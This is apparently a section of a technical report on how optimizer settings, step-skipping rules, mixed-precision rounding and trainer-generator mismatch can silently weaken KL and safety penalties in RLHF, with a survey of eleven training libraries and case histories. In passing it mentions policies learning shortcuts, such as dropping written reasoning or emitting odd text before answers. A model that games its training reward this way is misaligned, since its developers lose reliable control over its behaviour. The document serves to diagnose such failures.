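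Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* that multiplying every reward by a constant doesn't change Adam's updates when there is no KL penalty ($\beta=0$) and $\epsilon$ is negligible. With a KL penalty in the loss, the constant does change the updates, unless the trainer divides rewards by their group's standard deviation. A team that tests a new reward scale with the penalty off will see no difference, and may wrongly conclude that the scale won't matter once the penalty is on.

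Even a small $\epsilon$ can greatly shrink Adam's steps when gradients are clipped. PyTorch sets it to $10^{-8}$, but Fontana and colleagues note that some reinforcement learning code uses $10^{-5}$. If a trainer clips the gradient of a 32-billion-parameter model to a norm of 0.1, the typical gradient per weight is at most about $6\times10^{-7}$. With the larger $\epsilon$, Adam's steps would be roughly a twentieth of their normal size, for both the reward and the penalty.

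### Rules that discard a step

Some trainers skip an update if its gradient looks abnormal. This is easiest to justify when the gradient's norm isn't finite. Debian's packaged copy of PyTorch's *clip_grad.py* scales the gradient by the limit divided by the norm, so an infinite norm gives a factor of zero. Every finite coordinate becomes zero and the infinite one becomes NaN ("not a number"), which the optimizer then writes into the weights. verl's 2025 code skips the update if the norm isn't finite.

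Skipping a step with an infinite gradient loses little, because the gradient contains no usable correction. The exception is when the penalty itself causes the infinity. For example, a rule that skips these steps would skip every batch in which the unclamped k3 estimate of KL divergence overflowed.

LightRFT includes the same rule, but it appears not to work. In OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.strategy.fsdp.fsdp_optimizer*, a function should return −1 when the norm isn't finite, so that the trainer skips the step. But the function first multiplies the infinite norm by zero, which gives NaN, and it returns that instead. The test for −1 then fails, and the next operation turns every gradient into NaN. *Fix issue #5242 grad_norm and loss is nan* corrected the same expression in DeepSpeed, another training library. This bug ruins the model, so a team would notice it quickly.

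Rules that discard finite gradients are more dangerous for a penalty. *Source code for olmo_core.optim.skip_step_optimizer*, from the OLMo-core library for training OLMo language models, implements a rule that skips a step if its loss or gradient norm is more than six standard deviations above the mean of the previous 128 steps. Skipped steps still enter that history and raise the standard deviation, so if the gradient norm jumps far above its usual range and stays there, the rule skips four steps and accepts the fifth.

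If a large penalty gradient appears in only one batch in 50, the rule still discards it every time, because the history never contains more than two earlier examples. This zeroes the penalty on the batches where it is largest, while the reward trains the policy on the other 49.

Optax, an optimizer library for the JAX framework, offers a rule that skips any update whose squared gradient norm exceeds a fixed limit. The policy learns only from batches where the penalty's gradient stays within the limit, and it stops changing if there are none.

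*Source code for ding.torch_utils.optimizer_helper*, part of OpenDILab's general reinforcement learning library DI-engine, has an option that sets all gradients to zero when their norm is too large. The option is off by default. When it zeroes the gradients, Adam still runs, and momentum keeps the weights moving in their old direction. If the reward gradient has been steady for many steps, the first step with a zeroed gradient still moves a weight about 90 percent as far as usual. If the gradients keep being zeroed, the weight moves about as far as nine ordinary steps in total.

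Fontana and colleagues prove a similar result for PPO's ratio clip. When the clip zeroes a token's gradient partway through a batch, Adam's momentum still moves the policy further past the clipping boundary.

### The L2 penalty and AdamW

The best documented case of an optimizer weakening a penalty involves the L2 penalty, which is much simpler than a safety penalty. It adds $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss to keep the weights small, so its gradient on a weight $\theta$ is $\kappa\theta$. Plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ therefore shrinks every weight by the same fraction, $\eta\kappa$, per step. In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) showed that Adam does not, because it divides the whole gradient, including the penalty's part, by $\sqrt v$, where $v$ is a running average of the squared gradient. The fraction becomes $\eta\kappa/\sqrt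 v$, so the weights with the largest gradients shrink by the smallest fraction.

Take two weights, both equal to 1, whose task gradients fluctuate around zero with typical sizes of 10 and 0.1. Let $\eta = \kappa = 0.001$.

| Method | Weight | Fraction lost per step | Lost after 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with L2 | Both | $10^{-6}$ | 9.5% |
| Adam with L2 | Gradient size 10 | $10^{-7}$ | 1.0% |
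| Adam with L2 | Gradient size 0.1 | $10^{-5}$ | 63% |
| AdamW, $\kappa=0.01$ | Both | $10^{-5}$ | 63% |

A gradient 100 times as large makes the penalty act 100 times more slowly. Loshchilov and Hutter prove that no choice of L2 coefficient can make up for this when the optimizer scales the gradients of different weights by different amounts. Their fix, AdamW, subtracts $\eta\kappa\theta$ from each weight without dividing it by $\sqrt v$.

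They tested both versions on image classification. In a search over learning rates and penalty strengths on CIFAR-10, Adam's best results with an L2 penalty were about the same as with no penalty. In runs of 1,800 passes over the data, AdamW's test error was 15 percent lower than Adam's, and the relative improvement was the same on a small-image version of ImageNet. Many libraries had called their L2 penalty "weight decay", so a user could turn the setting on and get little of the expected effect.

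*Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) reports that a further correction to decoupled weight decay gives more stable weight and gradient norms than AdamW.

AdamW doesn't fix the same problem for a KL loss. Its decay pulls weights toward zero, not toward the reference model, and Adam still divides the KL gradient by the root mean square of recent gradients. The noisier the reward's gradient on a weight, the more slowly the KL loss corrects that weight. Adam reduces the reward's average effect on the weight by the same factor, so the point where the reward and the KL loss balance doesn't move, but a run of fixed length may end before the policy returns to it.

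### Conflicting gradients

The examples with exactly opposed gradients are extreme. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the cosine of the angle between a task gradient and a safety gradient in supervised fine-tuning on users' data. The cosine, which is −1 for opposite directions and 0 for a right angle, was 0.02 when the data contained no harmful examples, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful, and −0.16 when all of it was.

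Their method, SafeGrad, removes the part of the task gradient that opposes the safety gradient:

$$g_{\text{task}}'=g_{\text{task}}-\frac{g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{safe}}$$

SafeGrad computes its safety gradient from a forward KL divergence to the original model on 100 safety examples. When a quarter of the fine-tuning data was harmful, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model gave unsafe answers to 53.8 percent of harmful prompts after ordinary fine-tuning, 37.5 percent when safety examples were mixed in, and 4.2 percent with SafeGrad. Accuracy on the user's task was about 94 percent in all three cases.

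The projection may not explain all of SafeGrad's benefit, because SafeGrad also replaces ordinary training on refusals with the KL loss. At a cosine of −0.05, the projection shortens the task gradient by only about 0.1 percent, though a small opposing component can add up over many steps if it always points the same way. Adam can also partly undo the projection. For example, a safety gradient of $(1,1)$ and a projected task gradient of $(-1,1)$ are at right angles, but if Adam multiplies the first coordinate by ten, the task gradient becomes $(-10,1)$ and opposes the safety gradient again.

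*NeuronGuard* (2026) found conflicts in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. At each conflict, it randomly chooses whether to project the task gradient or the safety gradient, so that the same one isn't always reduced. If the two were exactly opposed, this would zero the safety gradient in half of these steps. Without clipping, a safety gradient of norm 50 in the other half would still far outweigh a task gradient of norm 1. A norm limit of 1 would shrink the safety gradient to the size of the task gradient, and the two would cancel on average. At the small cosines that Yi and colleagues measured, the projection would remove far less of the safety gradient.

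## Mixed precision

The calculations so far assume exact arithmetic. Trainers do most of their arithmetic in 16-bit formats to save time and memory, which can cause an update to be skipped when a correction is too large, or round a small correction to zero. Rounding also makes the training software and the text-generating software compute different probabilities for the same token, even when both use the same weights.

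### FP32, FP16 and BF16

A floating-point number divides its bits between an exponent, which sets the range, and a fraction, which sets how finely the format separates nearby values. FP32, the 32-bit format, has 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. FP16 has 5 and 10, and BF16 has 8 and 7.

| Format | Largest value | Smallest value at full precision | Spacing just above 1 | Spacing near −11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
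| FP32 | $3.4\times10^{38}$ | $1.2\times10^{-38}$ | 0.00000012 | 0.00000095 |
| FP16 | 65,504 | $6.1\times10^{-5}$ | 0.00098 | 0.0078 |
| BF16 | $3.4\times10^{38}$ | $1.2\times10^{-38}$ | 0.0078 | 0.0625 |

Trainers usually keep a master copy of the weights and Adam's running averages in FP32, and run the large matrix multiplications in BF16. The text generator gets a BF16 copy of the weights. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) found that all six open-source frameworks it examined, including verl and TRL, make this copy by rounding each master weight to the nearest BF16 value.

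### Loss scaling and skipped steps

FP16 has a narrow range, so small gradients can round to zero. PyTorch's *Automatic Mixed Precision package* prevents this with loss scaling:

1. The trainer multiplies the loss by a scale, which starts at 65,536.
2. The backward pass computes gradients that are 65,536 times their true size.
3. The trainer divides the weight gradients by the scale and checks them for infinities and invalid numbers.
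4. If it finds any, it skips the optimizer step and halves the scale. Otherwise it updates the weights.
5. After 2,000 steps in a row without a bad gradient, it doubles the scale.

These numbers are PyTorch's defaults. The starting scale is slightly above FP16's maximum of 65,504, so a gradient element of 1 overflows to infinity and cancels the update. A sudden large penalty gradient can therefore stop the update that would have reduced the penalty. Norm clipping can't prevent the overflow because it runs after the backward pass.

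| Largest gradient element | Scale at which it fits | Steps skipped first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,768 | 1 |
| 5 | 8,192 | 3 |
| 50 | 1,024 | 6 |
| 500 | 128 | 9 |

If every batch contains the penalty, the delay does little harm. A skipped step discards the reward's gradient too, and Adam's momentum doesn't move the weights because the optimizer doesn't run.

A penalty that appears only occasionally is more vulnerable. Suppose one batch in twenty produces a gradient element of 50. The trainer skips the first six of these batches, while the reward keeps training the policy on the batches in between. A run of 100 steps would lose all five of its corrections. In a longer run, the seventh correction would be applied, because the scale stays low until 2,000 steps in a row pass without an overflow. If the penalty appears less than once every 2,000 steps, the scale recovers each time and the correction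 is never applied.

Ordinary KL penalties rarely come near this limit, since trainers usually average the loss over many tokens. With $\beta=0.04$ and 10,000 tokens, a k2 penalty on a token whose log-probabilities under the policy and reference model differ by 10 nats gives a scaled gradient of about 2.6 at the model's output. With the same settings, unclamped k3 overflows at the output only if the policy has suppressed a token by more than about 12.4 nats relative to the reference model. BF16 has nearly the same range as FP32 and needs no loss scaling, so a BF16 run avoids the problem.

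Without loss scaling, FP16 can round the KL penalty's gradient to zero. When all rewards in a group are equal, only the KL loss has a gradient. With $\beta=0.001$, a log-ratio of 0.1 and 10,000 tokens, that gradient is $10^{-8}$ at the model's output. FP16 rounds anything below about $3\times10^{-8}$ to zero, so the correction disappears. Multiplying the loss by 65,536 raises the gradient to 0.00066, which FP16 can represent.

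The default scale may still be too small for some models. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the report on a large reasoning model, gives gradient sizes from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-5}$, most below $10^{-14}$. In FP16, a gradient of $10^{-14}$ would round to zero until the scale had doubled six times, which takes 12,000 steps at PyTorch's defaults. A team with gradients this small would need to start with a larger scale.

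### Rounded log-probabilities

BF16 values between −8 and −16 are 0.0625 apart. If the code stores log-probabilities in BF16, rounding can therefore erase or exaggerate small changes in an unlikely token's log-probability. The table starts from a token with a log-probability of −11 under the reference model.

| Policy's log-probability | True log-ratio | Log-ratio after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| −10.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
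| −10.96 | 0.04 | 0.0625 |
| −10.03 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| −0.98 | 10.02 | 10.02 |

Rounding removes the correction for tokens whose probability has hardly changed, whereas clamps and ratio clips remove it for tokens whose probability has changed a lot. With a k2 penalty, the token in the first row gets no correction, and the token in the last row gets almost exactly the right correction.

This makes rounding a much milder problem for a safety penalty. With $\beta=0.04$, the push missing from the first row is only 0.0008, and if the reward keeps raising the token's probability, the penalty soon takes effect. Most sampled tokens are also far more likely than this one, and BF16 represents their log-probabilities more finely, with a spacing of about 0.0005 near −0.1.

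Storing log-probabilities in FP32 helps only if the logits behind them are accurate. BF16 logits between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, and converting them to FP32 afterwards doesn't restore the lost digits.

### Updates too small for BF16 weights

Rounding the weights can erase the effect of large penalty gradients too. A weight of 0.02 has BF16 neighbors about 0.00012 away, so an update smaller than 0.00006 rounds back to the old value. With a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a typical Adam step is about 60 times too small. If the trainer stores its only copy of the weights in BF16, it loses each of these steps, so small updates never add up. A larger penalty gradient doesn't help, because Adam limits the step to about 3.2 times the learning rate even when the gradient suddenly jumps.

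In *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL*, Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues (2026) showed the effect on a very easy task. They rewarded a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for short answers, so the best policy was to stop immediately. With BF16 weights, the model did not learn this at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ but did at $10^{-5}$.

FP32 master weights accumulate small updates that BF16 rounding would discard. The text generator uses a BF16 copy of these weights, and a weight in that copy changes only when its master weight has moved far enough to round to a different BF16 value. Gao and Gao found that only 0.4 to 0.5 percent of the generator's weights changed per step in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The generator lagged the master weights by 50 to 150 steps, so a correction can take that long to affect the policy's output.

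The usual checks miss this lag because a trainer that computes probabilities in BF16 rounds the master weights the same way the generator does, so their probabilities agree. Gao and Gao measured an average log-probability difference of about 0.01 nats per token between the trainer and the generator. The difference grew to between 0.10 and 0.45 nats when they compared the unrounded master weights with the generator's copy.

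A KL loss computed in the same BF16 pass would also miss that movement. The penalty could then keep the rounded model near the reference while the master weights drift, which matters if the team releases the model in a finer format. In one coding run, Gao and Gao's trained model solved 58.5 percent of test problems with its master weights exported to BF16, but only 16.5 percent with them exported to FP16. They measured accuracy, not harm or distance from a reference model, but the drop shows that the FP16 version behaved differently from the BF16 model used in training.

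The remedy rounds each weight up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the master weight. The trainer must also compute its loss on the rounded copy, because training collapsed when it didn't. In 25 paired runs, the method finished more than a point ahead in 18 and behind in one. On the task where it finished behind, the policy quickly stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only answers. The slower updates of ordinary rounding had prevented this. Removing the lag therefore speeds up corrections but can also help the policy learn shortcuts like this one faster.

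### Disagreement between the trainer and the generator

Even with identical weights, the two programs can give the same token different probabilities, because they add numbers in different orders and round intermediate results at different points. In 2025, Yao, Liu and colleagues reported tokens to which the text generator vLLM gave a probability of 1 and the training software gave 0. Probabilities can also change within a single program when its batch or GPU configuration changes. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports that the maximum change in BF16 token probabilities across such configurations averaged about 0.01 for Qwen3-8B and 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B.

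*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolated the effect of the mismatch by building a generator that matches the trainer bit for bit. The training reward for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280 with vLLM, but reached 0.753 with the matched generator. The mismatch was the only intended difference between the runs, so this is strong evidence that it can cause a collapse by itself.

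In a smaller GRPO run, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, while the KL from the old policy stayed close to that of the matched run. The trainer computed both sides of that KL, so it didn't include the difference between the trainer and the generator. A KL to the reference model has the same limitation if the trainer computes both sides. It constrains the trainer's version of the policy, but users receive text from the generator's version.

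### FP16 and FP32 fixes

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, switched both programs from BF16 to FP16, whose values are eight times as finely spaced. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this reduced the mismatch over whole answers by a factor of about 24. On the 1,460 mathematics problems also used in the DPPO experiments, ordinary GRPO in BF16 peaked at 73 percent training accuracy in one library and 84 percent in another, then collapsed. FP16 training reached 99 percent. FP16 also improved stability in a 14-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. However, the switch brings back loss scaling and the risk of skipped corrections.

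Using FP32 for generation while training in BF16 also kept the smaller model stable, but generation took almost three times as long. It takes less compute to use FP32 only for the output head, the last layer, which produces the logits. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) estimates that about 98 percent of the logit difference between BF16 and FP16 arises in that layer.

For MiniMax-M1, using an FP32 head in both the generator and the trainer raised the correlation between their probabilities from about 0.9 to 0.99, and the reward, which had been stuck, began to grow. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) made the same change to an 8-billion-parameter model in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, and their projected pass rate for very long training rose from 0.52 to 0.61. But Qi and colleagues cite earlier runs that collapsed despite an FP32 head.

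In *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) used a more selective fix. They kept a few intermediate results in FP32 in the part of the trainer that encodes token positions, because vLLM doesn't round those results either. This prevented collapse in four Qwen-family models and added at most about 2 percent to training computation time. Yet in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the fix lowered the average mismatch measured before training by only 3.4 percent, from about 0.00074 to 0.00072 nats per token. The average mismatch is therefore a poor guide to whether a run will be stable.

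Higher precision in only one program can make the mismatch worse. Training on Dirhoussi and colleagues' short-answer task failed when the trainer used FP32 and the generator used BF16, but succeeded when both used FP32 or both used FP16. *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (2026) found that more precise formats moved one mixture-of-experts model further from its BF16 reference outputs.

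*Beyond Precision* (2026) disputes that precision is the main issue and proposes a learning-rate schedule instead. Gao and Gao agree that lower learning rates reduce the visible mismatch, but point out that lower rates also leave more updates too small to change the generator's weights.

### False movement in clips and masks

Ratio clips and masks respond the same way to a rounding difference as to a real change in the policy. Suppose the trainer's log-probability for a token is 0.25 nats higher than the generator's, purely because of rounding. The importance ratio is then 1.28, so PPO's clip removes the gradient if the advantage is positive, even though the policy hasn't changed. An error of −0.25 gives a ratio of 0.78, and the clip then removes the gradient if the advantage is negative, including when a penalty in the reward made it negative.

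Dirhoussi and colleagues traced the failure on their short-answer task to this false clipping. All runs below used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a BF16 generator.

| Trainer precision | PPO clip | Tokens clipped at step 3 | Learned the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | Normal | 1.0% | Yes |
| FP32 | Normal | 13.5% | No |
| FP32 | Effectively off | 0.0% | Yes |

The third run had the same kind of rounding error as the second, but it succeeded because the error no longer triggered the clip. The precision gap in the failing run averaged 0.076 nats per token and reached 3.05 on individual tokens. At a threshold of 0.5, an error of more than 1 nat would also trigger TorchRL's mask, which removes the token's KL loss as well.

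False movement is largest for unlikely tokens. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, explain this with an exact formula for the ratio $k$ of the trainer's probability to the generator's:

$$k-1=(1-p)\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$$

Here $p$ is the trainer's probability for the token and $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two programs' log-odds. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, the ratio is 1.64 for a token with a probability of 1 percent and 1.006 for one with a probability of 99 percent. Yu and colleagues found that the typical size of $\varepsilon$ hardly depends on the token's probability. A fixed limit on the ratio therefore acts mostly on unlikely tokens, including new exploits.

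One proposed cap on the ratio becomes tighter as the token becomes more likely. For very likely tokens, the first version was narrower than the rounding error in the stored log-probabilities, so it acted on that error instead of on real disagreement. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 29.0 percent with that version and 34.8 percent with a revised version that was never narrower than the rounding error.

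## How often these patterns appear in public code

The share of RLHF projects that contain these patterns is unknown. Papers that criticize KL code give examples instead of sampling projects. Tang and Munos report faulty KL gradients in "a number of open source projects and papers" and name two libraries, TRL and Open Instruct (the Allen Institute for AI's code for fine-tuning language models). Shah and colleagues note that no systematic study had covered all the KL estimators used in practice, and they tested only k1 and k3 themselves.

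Liu, Chen and colleagues checked a fixed set of libraries for division by answer length, and Gao and Gao checked a fixed set for BF16 rounding. Both found the problem in every library they checked. A coding choice can therefore spread widely, but neither check counted how many libraries clamp or mask a penalty.

### What eleven libraries contain

Source code and documentation for eleven libraries partly show how often these patterns appear. Besides those already discussed, the libraries include Open Instruct, OpenRLHF (an RLHF framework that spreads training over many GPUs) and SkyRL (a library for training agents on long tasks). TRL has two rows in the table below because its GRPO and PPO trainers handle the penalty differently. The Open Instruct row describes code posted in January 2025, and the SkyRL row comes from an appendix by Shah and colleagues. OmniSafe and FSRL limit a cost instead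 of a KL divergence, and Safe RLHF limits both.

The words in parentheses give the default setting.

| Trainer and version | Penalty and placement | Limit on the penalty | Dual-clip | Mask shared with the penalty | Skip or early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl, July 2026 | k3 in the loss (off) | k3 capped at 10 (on) | Cap at 3 (on) | Rejection mask (off) | Skips non-finite gradients (on in 2025) |
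| NeMo RL, undated | k3, differentiated (unknown) | KL capped at 10 (on) | Unknown | Unknown | Drops equal-reward groups (unknown) |
| TorchRL 0.11 | k3 in the loss (off) | None | None | Drift mask (off) | None in the loss code |
| TRL GRPO, 1.6.0 or later | k3 in the loss (off) | None in the formula | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| TRL PPO, undated | k1 in the reward (on) | Unknown | No setting for it | Unknown | No setting for it |
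| OpenRLHF 0.11.2 | Reward or loss (unknown) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Filters prompts by score (off) |
| LightRFT, undated | k1 in the reward (unknown) | None | Unknown | Unknown | Faulty skip for non-finite gradients |
| Open Instruct, January 2025 | k1 in the loss (unknown) | None | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| SkyRL, undated | k1 in the reward available (unknown) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
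| OmniSafe, undated | Cost in the advantage | Cost weight below 1 (on) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| FSRL, undated | Cost as a separate loss | Unknown | Reward loss only (off) | Unknown | Early stop at a KL of 0.03 (on) |
| Safe RLHF, training script | KL and cost | $\lambda$ capped at 5 (on) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

In the last four columns, 27 of the 48 cells are unknown, so any count has a small denominator.

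### Code, defaults and affected runs

A library can contain a pattern that its default settings never activate, and even when a pattern is active, it may be unknown whether it changed a run. The next table keeps these questions separate. The first count covers only trainers whose code or documentation shows whether they contain the pattern. The second covers only trainers that contain the pattern and have known defaults.

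| Pattern | Code contains it | Defaults activate it | Developers reported an affected run |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL loss whose average gradient is not that of the intended KL | 5 of 7 | 0 of 3 | Open Instruct |
| Cap on the KL estimate | 2 of 6 | 0 of 1 | None known |
| Dual-clip | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 | None known |
| Mask that also removes the KL loss | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | None known |

For caps, the nearest thing to a report of harm is Jung's untested warning about clamping the log-ratio.

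The zeros in the third column understate the risk. verl's *Config Explanation* for version 0.5 lists the KL loss as off, but with the comment "True for GRPO". A team that follows this comment gets k3, a coefficient of 0.001 and the cap of 10 by default. verl hard-codes the cap in its k3 code, while NeMo RL users can turn it off with a function argument.

In verl, dual-clip is on by default for the standard PPO loss and for the default loss in bypass mode, which calls the same function. The GSPO, CISPO and DPPO losses don't use it. The DPPO losses do read dual-clip's setting, `clip_ratio_c`, but they use it to cap the importance weight, and their fallback value is 20 instead of 3. A penalized token above that cap still gets a gradient that lowers its probability. Even with the standard loss, dual-clip can weaken a KL penalty only if the penalty is in the reward, an option that Shah and colleagues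 say verl users have to turn on.

Of the four language-model trainers with known defaults, only TRL's PPO trainer applies a KL penalty by default. It includes the penalty in the reward, using the k1 estimator and a coefficient of 0.05, and makes four passes over each batch with a ratio clip of 0.2 (Hugging Face, *PPO Trainer*). Ordinary ratio clipping therefore acts on the KL penalty by default, but it weakens such penalties only slightly.

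An optional setting in the same trainer is more dangerous. Users can choose k1 or k3 (k2 is reserved for logging), and the documentation describes k3 as an unbiased, lower-variance estimator that "appears to be a strictly better estimator". That description is reasonable when k3 is used only as a measurement, but this trainer puts the estimate in the reward. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, k3 in the reward made training collapse in the mathematics runs and tended to hurt the performance of a 4-billion-parameter model trained to predict the inputs and outputs of code. A user who follows the documentation's advice would replace k1's correct gradient with a badly biased one.

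TorchRL applies its drift mask to the KL penalty toward the reference model and also to an optional KL penalty toward the sampling policy. This second penalty measures the same distance as the mask, so it disappears once a token has drifted past the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a token that has risen by 0.9 nats is pushed down by k3 with a strength of 0.59 times the coefficient, while a token that has risen by 1.1 nats gets no push. Both options are off by default. A newer function, described in PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, returns the KL estimate for each token so that users can apply their own mask, for example to keep the KL penalty on tokens that the drift mask removes.

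Milder patterns are more common. verl, TRL's PPO trainer and OpenRLHF clip the gradient norm at 1.0 by default, which slows large corrections. verl and TRL's GRPO trainer divide rewards by the group's standard deviation by default, which weakens a KL loss if the user turns one on.

OpenRLHF's documentation recommends turning off gradient clipping with Muon, an alternative to AdamW, because the default limit of 1.0 "would clip away the Muon update". This warning is about the whole update, not a safety penalty, but it shows that a limit chosen for one optimizer can be wrong for another.

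Lists of recommended settings also go out of date. Shah and colleagues list the options that put k1 in the reward in verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL, and note that a fourth library, Prime-RL, seems to have removed its KL loss entirely. For OpenRLHF they use option names such as `kl_estimator`, but version 0.11.2 has reorganized many options under names such as `--algo.kl.init_coef`, so a team would need to check the current equivalents.

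### Copied code

These counts treat each library as separate evidence, but many of the libraries share code, formulas or developers. Comments in verl cite TRL's PPO trainer as the source of verl's advantage, policy-loss, value-loss and KL functions. The comment on the KL function includes the words "Copied from", but verl's developers may have added the cap of 10 themselves, since TRL's current GRPO documentation gives the k3 estimator without a cap.

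NeMo RL has the same two limits as verl. They seem more likely to come from a common source than from two teams independently picking the same pair of round numbers. If they do, the two libraries that cap the KL estimate reflect one decision.

Other projects copied verl's settings. siiRL has the same KL coefficient, estimator and comments as verl, including an unrelated comment about learning-rate warm-up. nano-verl's *Config Explanation* repeats most of the same lines. If these projects also copied the KL function, counting them would change "2 of 6" to "4 of 8" even though no other team had chosen a cap. Copies also don't receive later fixes automatically, so a project that copied verl's KL function before the k3+ option was added would have to add that option itself.

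A published formula can spread in the same way. *DeepSeekMath* put k3 in the loss, and TRL's GRPO trainer, TorchRL, NeMo RL and verl all offer k3 as a penalty that they differentiate. Tang and Munos say later papers borrow heavily from such loss designs. Four of the five trainers in the first row of the count therefore probably take their penalty from that one equation, while Open Instruct's k1 loss was a separate mistake.

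Developers move between projects too. Nathan Lambert and Shengyi Huang are credited as authors on both TRL and Tulu 3, the paper that Tang and Munos cite for Open Instruct. OpenRLHF's developers say they consulted the code design of two older projects, ColossalChat and DeepSpeed-Chat, early on. A better survey would trace each function to its origin and count origins instead of libraries. It would also report how many people use each library, because a fault in a popular library affects more runs than the same fault in ten libraries with few users.

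### Training curves that looked wrong

The clearest record of an affected run comes from Open Instruct. In *GRPO implementation update*, a public thread opened on January 29, 2025, the developer vwxyzjn (2025) described using the project's GRPO trainer to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems. The training score and answer length went up, but performance on the separate MATH evaluation seemed to suffer. Another contributor, gauravpandeyamu, had already written a fix for the KL term. With that fix and $\beta=0.03$, the KL rose even higher than before.

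gauravpandeyamu suspected the k1 estimator and explained why its gradient was wrong. vwxyzjn then launched a run for each of four estimators: k1, k2, k3, and k1 multiplied by the importance ratio. None of them seemed to control the KL. gauravpandeyamu suggested a reason, which was that a reward for correct final answers leaves the model free to write strange text before the answer, so $\beta$ might need to be higher.

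The real cause was that vwxyzjn had left out the command-line option that selects the estimator, so every run had used k1. With the option set, the other three estimators gave reasonable curves, while k1 produced a larger KL at a larger $\beta$. Raising $\beta$, as gauravpandeyamu had suggested, would have made the k1 runs worse.

The script vwxyzjn posted splits each batch into two updates, so k1's harmful effect on older samples may have added to the rise in KL.

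Plotting the KL to the reference model and comparing several values of $\beta$ helped the developers find the fault. A high KL in a single run could have had many causes, but a KL that rises with its own penalty coefficient indicates a problem with the penalty. A fault that affects only a few extreme tokens, such as a clamp, would be much harder to see in an average.

### Derivations and code review

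Other developers found faults by working through the math. Later commenters in the Open Instruct thread worked out that k3's gradient is also biased, and one proposed training with k2 while using k3 to monitor the KL. Liu, Liu and colleagues first criticized KL losses in a post on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and linked their later write-up to a proposed code change for OpenRLHF.

A derivation can expose a fault that the average KL curve can't show. Tang and Munos consider a family of estimators with an adjustable number $a$:

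$$k_a=k_1+a\,(e^u-1)$$

Every value of $a$ gives the correct average KL, but the average gradient is $a$ times the gradient of the forward KL. Setting $a=1$ gives k3, and $a=0$ gives k1. With $a=0.1$, the correction would be a tenth as strong as k3's.

Reading the code can answer questions that the documentation leaves unclear, such as which model TorchRL's drift mask compares the policy with. Hugging Face repeats an earlier mix-up in a passage on SAPO, a GRPO variant with smoother clipping, where it writes that GRPO removes gradients when the policy drifts too far "from the reference". The clip actually compares the current policy with the old policy.

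A reviewer who reads only a library's source code can't tell which options a team used or whether any token in its runs went past a clamp's limit. The posted Open Instruct code, for example, selected its estimator correctly, but the command that launched the runs contained the mistake.

### User reports

Users tend to report faults that stop a run or produce impossible numbers. The *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* for Unsloth, a library that speeds up fine-tuning, describes an option that masks answers cut off at the length limit. If enough answers are too long, every token is masked and the KL becomes an invalid number. Unsloth recommends turning the option off because of "some KL issues".

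The invalid number appears only when every answer reaches the length limit. If 15 of 16 answers reach it, one answer remains in the mask, so the average is still a valid number. The KL calculation then ignores the other 15 answers, and the log may look normal. The forum user whose TRL run skipped a batch also noticed a problem because the reported KL was a huge negative number. User reports therefore give a biased picture of how common these faults are, since users have little to report when a penalty stops working without visible signs.

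Warnings can also stay in discussion threads without reaching the documentation. In January 2025, vwxyzjn linked to an earlier TRL discussion as evidence that k3 "blows up" when it is part of the reward. TRL's PPO documentation still offers k3 for that use without a warning.

### The sign error of 2019

In the 2019 paper that introduced the adaptive KL controller, Ziegler and colleagues also described a bug that involved a wrong sign rather than a missing gradient. They had accidentally flipped the sign of the reward while reorganizing their code, so the model learned to write what human raters liked least. Because they had told the raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote nothing else.

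A flipped reward would usually produce incoherent text, according to Ziegler and colleagues, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The text stayed fluent, which suggests that the two sign changes canceled for the KL term. With $r$ for the raters' reward, the cases would be:

| Code | What the policy maximizes | Expected text |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | $r-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ | Fluent and well rated |
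| Whole reward flipped, including the penalty | $-r+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ | Incoherent |
| KL sign flipped a second time | $-r-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ | Fluent and badly rated |

In the last row, the KL penalty works as intended but makes the result worse, because it keeps the model's language coherent while the reward pushes the content in the wrong direction. A KL curve would have looked normal too, because the policy was staying near the reference model. Reading a few samples would have exposed the problem at once, but the team was asleep during training and found out only when it had finished.

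## Tests and monitors that would catch them

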